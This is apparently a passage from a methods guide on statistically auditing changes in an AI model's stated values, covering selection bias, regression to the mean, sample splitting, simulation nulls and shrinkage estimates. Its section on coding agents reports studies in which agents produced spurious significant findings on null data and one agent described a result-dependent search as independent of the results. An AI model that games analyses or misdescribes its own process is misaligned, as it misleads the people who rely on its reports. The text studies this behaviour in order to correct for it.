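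Across 41 combinations of model and benchmark, the selected steps did 14.8 percentage points better than average when Atri and Luo used the same continuations to select and score them. This gap can't be negative, because the highest of several rates is never below their average. Atri and Luo therefore also scored selected steps on separate continuations.

| Selection | Scoring | Coverage | Advantage (95% interval) |
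|---|---|---|---|
| Eight new continuations | The same eight | 5 combinations | 14.25 points (12.00 to 16.35) |
| Four stored continuations | Eight new ones | 5 combinations | 2.01 points (1.04 to 3.66) |
| Four new continuations | Four other new ones | 5 combinations | 4.25 points (2.51 to 6.63) |
| Two stored continuations | The other two stored ones | 38 combinations | 11.03 points (7.74 to 14.54) |

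The 12-point difference between 14.25 and 2.01 cannot all be attributed to luck because, as Atri and Luo stress, each protocol estimates the advantage of a different selector. A step chosen on eight continuations should be better than one chosen on four, so the held-out figures for four understate what selecting on eight achieves. The breeders' formula gives a rough limit to this effect. Doubling the draws can at most double the reliability, which multiplies the true lead by at most √2. If selecting on four continuations gives a true lead of 4.25 points, selecting on eight gives at most about 6, so at least 8 of the 14.25 points are probably luck. A real advantage remains in every row, since none of the held-out intervals includes zero.

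The last row is harder to explain. Selecting on only two continuations should be the least accurate, yet the advantage is much larger than in the other held-out rows. The different mix of models and benchmarks may fully explain this. But continuations from the same collection can also share features such as random seeds or server conditions, which splitting them would not remove. Atri and Luo collected 13 of the 41 combinations again with a separate seed for each request. An auditor who splits stored answers can run a similar check by collecting a few new ones.

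In their experiments, which used four continuations per step, several steps often tied for best. A selector trained on labels that always chose the earliest tied step did worse than random placement in all five runs, but one trained on labels with ties broken at random did better than random placement in all five. A list of value items also has an order, so if the items on honesty come first, choosing the earliest tied item will favour honesty.

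### Getting more from draws already taken

An auditor who can't collect new answers can recover part of what a plain split discards. The simplest way is to select on half A and measure on half B, then do the reverse and average the two results. Atri and Luo did this when they compared the selected steps with the best rule based only on a step's position in the chain. The advantage was 2.75 points in one direction and 2.48 in the other.

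Each direction gives an unbiased estimate, but their average combines results from two different lists of values. In the invented audit, about 21 items reach 9 of 10 in each half, and only about seven reach it in both. The average describes how values chosen by this rule tend to behave, so it suits a claim about strong values in general but not a claim about a particular one. The two estimates also use overlapping data, so the auditor can't calculate the standard error as if they came from separate audits.

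Data carving selects items using one half of the draws but measures them using all the draws, correcting the selection half for the fact that the item passed. Suppose an item must score at least 9 of 10 to pass, and one scores 10 in the first half and 9 in the second. Splitting uses only the second half and gives a 95% interval with a lower limit of 0.56. Carving raises this limit to 0.65 because it also counts the perfect first score as evidence. If the item had barely passed with 9, carving would give 0.53, slightly lower than splitting. Carving is more powerful on average, but it needs an explicit selection rule, and Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it is not readily available.

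Some datasets give only totals, such as 18 endorsements in 20 draws. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to split a single number into independent parts. For a count of endorsements, the auditor can simulate taking ten balls at random from a bag of 20, of which 18 are marked, and count the marked ones taken. That count and the number of marked balls left in the bag behave exactly like the endorsement counts from two separate sets of ten draws. If the individual answers are available, thinning is the same as splitting them at random.

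Thinning can't divide a single yes/no answer, so it doesn't help with a baseline of one answer per item. It also depends on the statistical model being right. For normally distributed ratings, the auditor adds and subtracts random noise whose size depends on the variance of the ratings. If the true standard deviation is 2.5 points and the auditor assumes 2, the errors in the two halves of an even split correlate at 0.22, so some of the luck that affected selection also affects the measurement. In a practical case from the review by Neufeld and colleagues, thinning produced too many small p-values for blood cells of a single type, where no gene should have differed between groups, probably because the gene counts did not follow the assumed distribution.

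*Data fission* (2021) does not require the parts to be independent. The auditor could, for instance, copy the yes/no answers, flip each copied answer with a known probability, select items using the altered copies, and then analyse the original answers conditional on those copies. This allows any selection procedure and works even with only one answer per item, but the analysis after selection can be difficult, and standard software does not handle it.

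Randomised selection, such as the 2% lottery in the previous section, also uses all the original data for measurement. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with a randomized response*, treat data splitting as a special case in which the randomness comes from the choice of observations used for selection. They also found an advantage of randomised selection unrelated to interval length. In their example, a researcher reports an average only if it is more than two standard errors above zero. If each observation is either −1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the true mean is −0.5 and the average is very rarely reported. When it is, the usual correction, which assumes a normal distribution, gives wrong p-values even in very large samples. Adding noise with a suitable distribution before the check makes the p-values valid in large samples.

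In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations with 200 observations, randomised selection gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning when all three selected equally well. But randomised selection needs a separate correction for each new selection rule.

### Using the same holdout more than once

A split protects only one round of selection. If the auditor looks at the fresh baseline, drops two items, rewrites a prompt and measures again on the same answers, those answers have become selection data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure called Thresholdout for analysts who need to reuse a holdout, the data reserved for checking.

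The analyst explores the training data freely but can query the holdout only through the procedure. For each question, such as how often the model endorses an item, the procedure compares the training average with the holdout average. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these holdout averages, the procedure stops answering questions.

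With a budget of one, the theorem requires a holdout of about 1.4 million complete runs of the questionnaire to guarantee that answers to 100 questions are accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Such bounds cover even the worst possible analyst, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that people who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than the theory allows.

That paper's own method, REUSE, is for AI agents that keep testing changes to themselves on one benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change passed, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of passes and failures. If the auditor of a value list has already seen three pass-or-fail results from the holdout, there are eight possible sequences, and dividing the error equally lowers a 5% significance level to about 0.6%. After ten results, it is about 0.005%. These methods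 make sense when the data are irreplaceable, for example because the model has been withdrawn. While the model is still available, the auditor can collect 200 new answers to get another clean baseline for the ten selected items.

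## Simulating an audit in which nothing changed

Sample splitting needs answers that played no part in the selection. Sometimes the auditor has none, only a baseline and a retest of the selected items, with no further access to the model. The auditor can still work out how far an unchanged model's scores would have fallen under the same selection rule, and compare the observed fall with that figure instead of zero. The simulation null is the range of results that the whole audit, including selection, would give if the model had not changed.

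### The algorithm

The auditor needs the baseline counts of all the items, the selection rule and the number of draws at each stage.

1. Estimate the mean and spread of the true rates from the baseline, after removing the part of the spread that is noise.
2. Draw a true rate for each item from a distribution with that mean and spread.
3. Draw a baseline count for each item from its true rate.
4. Apply the actual selection rule to these counts.
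5. For each item that passes, draw a retest count from the same true rate.
6. Record the average fall.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 several thousand times.

With B simulated audits, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of simulated falls at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both counts treats the observed audit as one of the possible results, so the p-value can never be 0.

Step 5 produces the regression to the mean. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) applies the same idea to students whose marks changed between a midterm and a final exam. Its main simulations give each student a stable ability, so students who were lucky on the midterm tend to get a lower mark on the final, even if no one cheated. The simulations also cap marks at 100. Simulated counts of endorsements automatically have a maximum, but an auditor who simulates ratings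 has to keep them within the ends of the scale.

*Machine individuality* (2026) uses a similar simulation to test whether language models rate particular items in idiosyncratic ways. Each simulated dataset included a general tendency for every model and a general level for every item, both newly drawn from the fitted distributions, but no idiosyncrasy. The researchers then refitted their full statistical model to see how much idiosyncrasy they would find anyway. They did this 100 times for each kind of rating, with about 5.4 million observations each time. By the formula above, 100 simulations can't give a p-value below about 0.01.

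### The running example

In the invented audit, the true rates follow a Beta(14, 6) distribution and about ten items pass. A single selected item's fall has a standard deviation of about 11 points, which reflects uncertainty about its true rate and chance variation in the retest. The average fall across ten items centres on 11 points in the simulation, with a standard deviation of about 3.4.

Suppose the auditor observed a fall of 16 points. About 8% of audits of an unchanged model would show a fall at least that large, so 16 points is not clear evidence of erosion. The best estimate of the real loss is 5 points, the amount by which the observed fall exceeds the centre of the simulated falls, but the data are also compatible with no loss and with a loss of more than 10 points. The observed fall would have to reach about 17 points to be significant at the 5% level.

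This comparison is almost no more precise than one with a fresh baseline of 20 draws per item, where the change has a standard error of about 4 points. The centre of the simulation null depends on the estimated reliability, which has a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 items. An error of that size moves the predicted fall by about 1.6 points. The auditor can allow for this by resampling the items and estimating the mean and spread again before each simulated audit, which raises the null's standard deviation to about 3.8 points.

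The simulation must also reproduce any change in method between the first test and the retest. If the retest used new wordings and a quarter of the variance in true rates comes from wording, step 5 needs a new wording effect for each item. The predicted fall is then about 14 points instead of 11, and more than a quarter of audits of an unchanged model would show a fall of 16 points or more.

An auditor can check the finished procedure on simulated data. Linden tested his correction in 58 simulated scenarios. He used the 16 that contained regression to the mean but no treatment effect to check whether the test rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of cases, as intended. Each of the 16 used between 5,000 and 50,000 simulated studies.

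### The trap of simulating from observed rates

It is tempting to skip the first step and treat the observed rates as the true ones, since they are the best-known numbers in the audit. But the observed rates already contain one round of noise, and the simulation adds another. In the invented audit, the true rates have a variance of 0.01 and the observed rates have a variance of 0.02. A simulation from the observed rates therefore starts with twice the real variance. The noise it adds is about 0.0095, so

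predicted reliability = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0095) ≈ 0.68

The correct value is 0.5. With 0.32, the simulation predicts that an item at 0.95 will fall by 0.32 × 25 = 8 points instead of 12.5. The predicted fall is too small because the simulation counts much of the luck in the baseline as real strength.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the items don't differ at all. The next table compares both mistakes with the correct simulation.

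| Assumed true rates | Reliability | Predicted fall at 0.95 | Items that pass | Average predicted fall of those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.70 | 0 | 25 points | 3 to 4 | 21 points |
| Beta(14, 6) | 0.5 | 12.5 points | 10 | 11 points |
| The observed rates | 0.68 | 8 points | 16 | 7 points |

If the audits were simulated from the observed rates, nearly half of all audits of an unchanged model would look significant at the 5% level, and a fall of 16 points would seem to have a probability below 1 in 1,000. Comparing the number of items selected reveals the mistake. If the real audit selected ten items and the simulated audits typically select 16, the assumed spread is too wide.

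Statisticians met the same trap when they tried to correct the largest of many estimates. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) gives the definition of selection bias on which one such correction rests. For the estimate with rank k, it is

βₖ = E[ δ̂₍ₖ₎ − δⱼ₍ₖ₎ ]

where δ̂₍ₖ₎ is the estimate at that rank and δⱼ₍ₖ₎ is the true value of whichever item holds the rank. In 2013, Simon and Simon proposed estimating βₖ by simulating new data with the observed estimates as the true values. They acknowledged that this estimate is itself biased, as *Post-selection point and interval estimation of signal sizes in Gaussian samples* (2014) recounts, and suggested a second round of simulation to measure the additional bias.

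For the item at 0.95, the second round would start from the first round's results and predict a fall of about 6 points, about 2 less than the first round's 8. The auditor adds this difference to the original 8 and gets about 10, which is closer to 12.5 but still too low. In Simon and Simon's own comparison, a method that first estimates the distribution of the true values seemed to do slightly better.

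An auditor who corrects too strongly for selection bias would dismiss a real erosion of a value as noise. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares eight ways of estimating the value of the best option in an experiment, including several resampling methods. The winner's curse was largest with small samples, noisy data and near-ties, and correcting for it helped in those cases. But with very small samples, the resampling methods often overcorrected, making the winner look worse than it was. When one option was clearly best, the uncorrected estimate often had the smallest average squared error.

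### Repeating the selection

The simulation needs step 4 to reproduce the luck that helped the ten items pass. An auditor who already knows which items passed might leave this step out and simulate only those ten.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured what happens when a test doesn't repeat the search for the best model. Computer models predicted a person's medical condition from wrist or phone sensors, and researchers reported the best of several candidates. Alve shuffled the diagnoses among the participants to see what chance could produce. One version of the test refitted only the winning model to the shuffled data, and the other repeated the whole search. The simulated data contained no real relationship between sensor readings and diagnoses, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of cases.

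| Candidate models | Rejections, winner only | Rejections, search repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

With eight candidates, repeating the search raised the average score under shuffling from 0.48 to 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.56 after such a search is therefore no better than chance. Each row comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The 24% is probably six studies out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 45%. The effect is in the direction theory predicts, but its size is uncertain. Alve also points out that repeating the search can't correct for choices researchers made after seeing earlier results, because those choices are not part of the procedure being repeated.

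A value auditor who has retested all 100 items can shuffle the answers instead of running a simulation. If nothing changed, it doesn't matter which of an item's 40 answers came from the baseline and which from the retest. The auditor randomly splits them into a pretend baseline and a pretend retest of 20 answers each, applies the threshold to the pretend baselines, and records the fall. This requires no estimate of the spread and no Beta distribution, but it takes 4,000 answers instead of about 2,200.

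If the auditor shuffles only the answers to the ten items that actually passed, the simulated falls centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. An ordinary 11-point fall is then more than three standard deviations from zero and looks like clear erosion.

Tests that rely on symmetry fail for the same reason. *Lost in Translation* (2026) examines whether translating a test of social bias changes a model's scores. It assumes that if language made no difference, each item's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. That is reasonable for a complete set of 360 items, but not for the strongest ten, most of which should score lower even if language made no difference.

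### Shuffled changes after tool use

Shuffling changes among all the cases can still leave out regression to the mean. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's confidence in the correct answer changes after it runs Python code or searches Wikipedia. Tools helped when the model's starting confidence was low but often did harm when it was high. They recognised that regression to the mean could produce this pattern, so they kept each case's starting confidence, randomly reassigned the observed changes among cases, and counted how often confidence in the correct answer would drop from above 50% to below it.

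| Cases | Observed drops | Changes shuffled among similar tool calls | Changes shuffled among questions of similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence above the typical level after tool use (13,756 cases) | 15.3% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Starting confidence of at least 80% (11,521 cases) | 16.3% | 5.5% | 10.3% |

None of the 1,000 shuffles reached the observed rate in any comparison. Matching on difficulty roughly halved the excess, to between 5 and 6 points.

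However, this shuffle removes the link that causes regression to the mean. A starting value that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, and the shuffle assigns that fall to another case. If the invented auditor shuffled the changes of all 100 items but kept their baselines, the ten strongest would show an average change of zero instead of a fall of 11 points. Matching on difficulty restores part of the link, because easy questions then exchange changes only with other easy questions. But Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by a question's average starting confidence, which doesn't capture chance variation in a single attempt. The excess of 5 to 6 points may therefore still include some regression. Continuing the same cases without the tool would be a more direct comparison.

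### Searching for the kind of value that weakened

After finding a fall, an auditor may want to know which kinds of value weakened, such as whether items about money or items with long questions fell most. Comparing items by many such properties is another form of selection, so the largest difference will be partly luck.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure for the similar problem of finding which properties of a question are associated with a model's errors. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties in advance and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the "lift" is the error rate among discovery questions that have it minus the rate among those that don't.

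To see what chance can produce, JANUS makes decoys. It takes a property from the list and shuffles its yes/no labels among the questions, which preserves the number of each but breaks any connection with errors. With L real properties and K decoys, it then estimates the share of false findings at a threshold τ:

estimated false share = (L/K) × (decoys with a lift of at least τ) / (real properties with a lift of at least τ)

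JANUS uses the absolute value of each lift and sets the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. Each property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the holdout set.

The researchers first tested JANUS on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in linked tables. They had made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model's error rate was 65% on those and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed the three-lookup property, four combinations that included it, and a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables. The three largest lifts all shrank between discovery and holdout, one of them from 67 to 48 points, while the three smaller ones grew. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

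JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, texts with many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every reported pattern was false. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false findings when running many tests. They also planted one real difference in simulated data to see how often JANUS confirmed it.

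| Audit | Real properties / decoys | Any false pattern, before holdout | Any false pattern, after holdout | The same with Benjamini–Hochberg | A real 15-point difference confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 / 200 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 7 / 100 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 / 100 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The false-report rate for LongBench v2 is high because there are too few decoys. If the 41 real properties are no better than the 100 decoys, there is about a 29% chance (41/141) that a real property has the largest lift. No decoy then reaches that lift, so the estimated false share is zero and the property passes. Increasing the number of decoys to 1,000 lowered the false-report rate after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%.

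The low power is a bigger problem for an auditor. JANUS confirmed a planted difference in 80% of simulations only when the difference was about 36 points or more, or about 46 in the LongBench v2 setting. An auditor who tests 100 value items and finds no kind of value that weakened more than the others has learned very little. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found the same six patterns in the linked tables with fewer false reports, so the decoys have no clear advantage where such standard tests are available.

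In Cacioli's comparison of model versions, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at economics, law and psychology. Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't explain this because it doesn't depend on the subject. But it does depend on baseline accuracy, and some subjects may have had more questions that started with high accuracy than others. A simulation that applied the study's exclusion rule to an unchanged model and sorted the results by subject would show how large a difference between subjects regression alone would produce.

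### How much agreement a stable ranking would show

The same reasoning applies when an auditor measures stability as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Models will rank somewhat differently on two sets of items about the same values even if every model is perfectly stable, so 0.4 may be the highest correlation possible with those data.

*GYROval* estimates this limit. It places 20 models on two scales, from sacred to secular values and from obedience to emancipation. Its scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles, such as advising someone or judging another person's behaviour. The researchers ranked the models separately within each theme and each role and calculated the average correlation between the rankings. To estimate the limit, they moved items between themes or between roles within matched groups and recalculated the correlation, repeating this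 800 times. The regrouped rankings differ only because they are based on different items, so their average correlation is what we would expect if the models' values were perfectly stable.

| What varied | Scale | Observed correlation | Average ceiling | Percentile among the simulated ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Sacred–secular | 0.41 | 0.44 | 29th |
| Theme | Obedience–emancipation | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1st |
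| Role | Sacred–secular | 0.35 | 0.56 | Below the 1st |
| Role | Obedience–emancipation | 0.65 | 0.80 | Below the 1st |

On the sacred–secular scale, the ranking of models is about as stable across themes as it could be, while changing the role reorders them. The two correlations are similarly low, at 0.41 and 0.35, despite this difference. The highest correlation in the table, 0.65, is also clearly below its ceiling.

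In the comparisons between English and Russian and between two sampling temperatures, the models answered the same scenarios both times. The researchers set these ceilings by randomly splitting repeated runs. Both ceilings were 1.00 because answers at temperature 0 hardly vary. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.90 between languages, and 0.97 and 0.99 between temperatures. The temperature ceiling is probably slightly too high, since one side of that comparison used a higher temperature and so had more sampling noise than the split runs.

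An auditor can also measure the effect of irrelevant changes directly. *Lost in Translation* reworded the bias test without changing its language or meaning. The changes in individual items had a standard deviation of 0.20 after rewording, almost the same as the 0.21 after translation. Even if nothing has changed, the average of n such changes will typically lie

σ√(2/(πn))

away from zero in one direction or the other. With σ = 0.20, this is 0.008 for 360 items but 0.05 for ten. Reports that give only the size of an average change, without its sign, should therefore compare it with this figure. It applies to items chosen without looking at their scores. For the strongest items, the expected fall comes on top.

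### When an AI agent chooses the analysis

All these methods require the auditor to repeat the selection, which is difficult if a person selected the result by judgment. But if an AI agent chose which result to report, the auditor can run the agent again. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use such reruns to correct the p-values from statistical analyses that agents write and run themselves. Four current agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases when given simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling finding.

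The correction starts with the agent's reported p-value, u, and the code that produced it.

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without repeating any observation.
2. Run the original code on each one. Put the subsample in the favourable group if its p-value is at most u, and in the other group if not.
3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions.
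4. Count how often the agent chooses the same analysis again. Call this share a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the other.

The corrected p-value is

p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. In one application, an agent studied immigration and support for the welfare state and reported p = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which raises the p-value to about 0.030. In its log, the agent had described its search as a check that did not depend on the results.

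In simulations without real effects, the correction reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies with a fictitious treatment, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%. The corrected test also missed more real effects than a test fixed in advance. It detected a moderate effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for the fixed test, and a larger effect 88% of the time, compared with 99%.

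The method assumes that the agent reports its analysis truthfully and selects in much the same way on smaller datasets. It also becomes imprecise when the agent rarely repeats a choice. In the simulations without effects, agents chose the original analysis again in only about 0.3% of unfavourable subsamples, and in 19 of 99 cases no copy chose it again.

Some agents tried to correct their own p-values for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues show why this doesn't work reliably. In 200 runs on data with a shuffled treatment, one agent's count ranged from 12 to 1,252 tests, because what it tried depended on what it found. The count also leaves out analyses the agent would have tried on other data.

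An auditor who asks an agent to find the values that weakened most could run the same procedure on simulated audits in which nothing changed. The auditor keeps the questions, replaces the answer counts with counts simulated from an unchanged model, and lets a fresh copy of the agent choose its headline result each time. This requires simulated retests of every item the agent could see in the real data. Each dataset's description also has to match its contents, because agents in the replay experiments noticed mismatches and spent time trying to explain them. With 99 simulated audits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

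## Shrinkage and reliability corrections

A simulation null shows how far the selected items should fall as a group. Shrinkage corrects each item's estimate by moving it towards the group average in proportion to its unreliability. This requires a good description of how the true rates are distributed, but no new answers.

### The estimate for a count of answers

For an item with X endorsements in n draws, the shrunken estimate is the expected true rate under a Beta(a, b) distribution, as before:

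(a + X) / (a + b + n)

The prior, meaning the distribution of true rates before we look at an item's own answers, acts like extra answers. In the invented audit, Beta(14, 6) adds 14 endorsements and 6 rejections to each item's 20 answers. The estimates for items with 18, 19 and 20 endorsements are therefore 0.80, 0.825 and 0.85, the same as their expected retest rates.

A real auditor doesn't know a and b. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the whole list of items. The simplest way is to match the mean and the spread. If the observed rates average 0.70 and the baseline gives a reliability of r = 0.5, then

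a + b = n(1 − r)/r = 20, so a = 0.70 × 20 = 14 and b = 6

Because r is uncertain with only 100 items, the fitted a + b could easily be anywhere from 15 to 27, which moves the estimate for an item at 19 of 20 by just under 2 points either way.

The auditor has to fit the prior to all the items, including those that failed the threshold. Suppose the auditor fits it only to the ten selected items, of which six have 18 endorsements, three have 19 and one has 20. Their observed rates vary less than noise alone would produce, so the estimated reliability is zero. Every item's estimate then shrinks to the ten items' average of 0.925, which still includes the overestimate from selection.

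| Endorsements | Raw rate | Conditional estimate | Shrunken estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.825 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.94 |

A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right. The three estimates differ because they use different information. The raw rate uses only the item's own answers. The conditional estimate, from the truncated binomial distribution, adds the selection rule but does not use the other items, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* notes of the same method in genetics. The shrunken estimate uses the other 99 items, which show that true rates near zero are rare in this list.

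### Tweedie's formula

Averages of ratings often have roughly normal errors. For these, Tweedie's formula gives the expected true value μ behind an observed score z without naming a prior:

E[μ given z] = z + σ² × (d/dz) log m(z)

Here σ² is the noise variance and m(z) is the density of the observed scores, roughly a smoothed histogram. Above its peak, the density falls, so the slope of log m(z) is negative and the estimate is lower than the observed score. If the density is a bell curve with mean M and variance V, the slope is −(z − M)/V and the estimate becomes M + (1 − σ²/V)(z − M), which is the regression formula again. For other shapes, the proportion of shrinkage varies with the score.

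Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Bradley Efron examined it as a correction for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). His paper *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies it to gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. The gene with the largest difference between the two groups scored 5.29 standard errors, which the formula lowers to 4.09.

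García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, explain how to estimate the density. The analyst sorts the scores into bins of equal width, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the expected counts, and takes the slope of that curve. The examples in the notes have 1,000 or 5,000 scores, but with 100 value items, only about the top ten would determine the slope where the auditor needs it. The method also requires a known noise variance and independent errors, and *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* highlights the independence assumption. Counts close to 20 of 20 are too skewed for the normal version, so the Beta estimate suits them better.

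A curve that fits the histogram well can still give impossible estimates. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the formula holds only if m could arise by adding normal noise to some real distribution of true values, and ordinary curve fitting doesn't guarantee this. The auditor can at least check that a higher observed score never produces a lower estimate. With a valid m that can't happen, because the slope of the estimate in z equals the variance of μ given z divided by σ², which can't be negative.

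Different items can shrink towards different averages. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) lets the density depend on known features of each item. Suppose the invented audit has 50 items about honesty with an average true rate of 0.75 and 50 about loyalty with an average of 0.65, and the overall spread is unchanged. An item that scores 19 out of 20 then has an expected true rate of 0.84 if it is about honesty and 0.77 if it is about loyalty, instead of 0.825 for both.

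### Whether selection changes a Bayesian estimate

The shrunken estimate for an item that scored 19 out of 20 is 0.825, whether the auditor picked it in advance or because of its high score. Philip Dawid explained why in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes. A Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, including the fact that the item passed, so learning that again doesn't change the estimate. Dawid found this troubling because Bayesian results often match ordinary uncorrected ones, which everyone agrees are wrong after selection.

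Senn (2008) demonstrated the argument with simulated drugs in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true effects with a variance of 1 and measured them with a noise variance of 4. He took one drug at random from each of 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement from each of the other 500. Although the second group had higher measurements, the line predicting the true effect from the measurement had nearly the same slope in both groups (0.19 and 0.20), so a given measurement implied about the same true effect however he had chosen the drug.

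The argument works only if the prior is right. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that adopting a full prior is like having already seen the true values of thousands of similar cases, so the other nine drugs add almost nothing. In a comment published with the post, Dawid warned that selection can greatly increase the sensitivity of the results to the choice of prior. This happens in the invented audit if the auditor claims no prior knowledge and uses a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). For an item in the middle of the list, with 14 of 20 endorsements, the estimate is 0.68 instead of the correct 0.70. For an item at the top, with 19 of 20, it is 0.91 instead of 0.825, which is more than 8 percentage points too high.

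Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, argues that Bayesian estimates do need correcting in two cases. One is when the prior is meant to be uninformative, like the flat prior above. The other depends on how the selected result came about, which García Rasines explains with university admissions. If a school's students take an exam and the university admits those above a threshold, a tutor who wants to know one admitted student's ability needs no correction beyond the right prior. A tutor who wants to know the school's average ability from the admitted students' marks does need one, because the school stayed the same while low marks dropped out of view. In that case the analyst has to divide by the probability of selection:

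corrected posterior ∝ prior(p) × P(data given p) / P(selected given p)

Choosing ten items from 100 is like the tutor's first task, since each item has its own true rate. The second case would arise if the auditor chose one item in advance, repeated a 20-draw run until one had at least 18 endorsements, and reported only that run. If the reported run had 19 endorsements, the corrected estimate would be 0.73 instead of 0.825. Senn (2013) similarly warns about splitting 200 measurements of one treatment into ten batches and reporting the best one.

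Even the right prior may not determine how much to shrink an estimate, because value items may come in families. In another of Senn's examples, from 2008, the best drug measures 3 and the others average 1, with a noise variance of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1. If all the effects come independently from one known distribution, the estimate for the best drug is 2, however many others there are. If the drugs belong to a chemical class with its own unknown average, the estimate with 100 drugs ranges from about 1 to 2.25, depending on how much of the prior variance lies between classes. Data from a single class provide little information about that split, so the analyst has to supply it. An auditor who measured only honesty items would have the same problem.

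### Fixed commitments in a list of weak ones

Shrinkage does the most harm when a few values really do differ from the rest. Suppose the model endorses five of the 100 items every time, while the true rates of the other 95 follow a Beta(14, 6) distribution. Matching the mean and variance of all 100 true rates gives a prior of approximately Beta(9.9, 3.9). An item with 20 of 20 endorsements then gets an estimate of 0.88, which is 12 percentage points too low for the five fixed commitments. If the model later endorsed one of them only 88% of the time, the auditor would see the score that shrinkage predicted and dismiss a real decline as noise.

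A prior that allows for two kinds of item does much better. On average, about 5.8 items would score 20 out of 20, of which five would be fixed commitments and 0.8 would be ordinary items that did so by chance. An item with a perfect score therefore has an 86% probability of being a fixed commitment, and its expected true rate is 0.98.

The auditor can look for this problem in the histogram, which shows six perfect scores where the fitted Beta curve predicts about two. Twenty new draws per item would be more decisive, because an ordinary item that scored 20 of 20 has only a 7% chance of doing so again. The opposite error occurs when an item with a true rate of 0.60 scores 18 of 20, as sometimes happens, and gets a credible interval of 0.67 to 0.91, which excludes the true rate. Credible intervals cover the true rate at the stated level on average over the list, but not for each true rate,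 and García Rasines shows that selection makes this unevenness worse.

### The Reliable Change Index

An auditor may also want to know which individual items changed. Clinical psychologists face this question when a patient's score changes during therapy, and since 1991 they have used the Reliable Change Index. For an item whose observed rate goes from p̂ to q̂:

RCI = (q̂ − p̂) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

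SD is the standard deviation of the scores, r is their reliability, and SEM is the typical size of the error in one score. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli used this index in the comparison of model versions described earlier, with ten answers to each of 2,000 questions.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
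| Reliably improved | 11.0% of questions | 15.3% |
| Reliably declined | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Median size of the reliable changes | 50 points | 90 points |

The gains in average accuracy are small, but the underlying changes are much larger and go in both directions. Cacioli attributes the pattern at the extremes to regression towards the middle, but does not estimate what share of the changes it explains. He attributes the rest to differences in training and to sampling noise.

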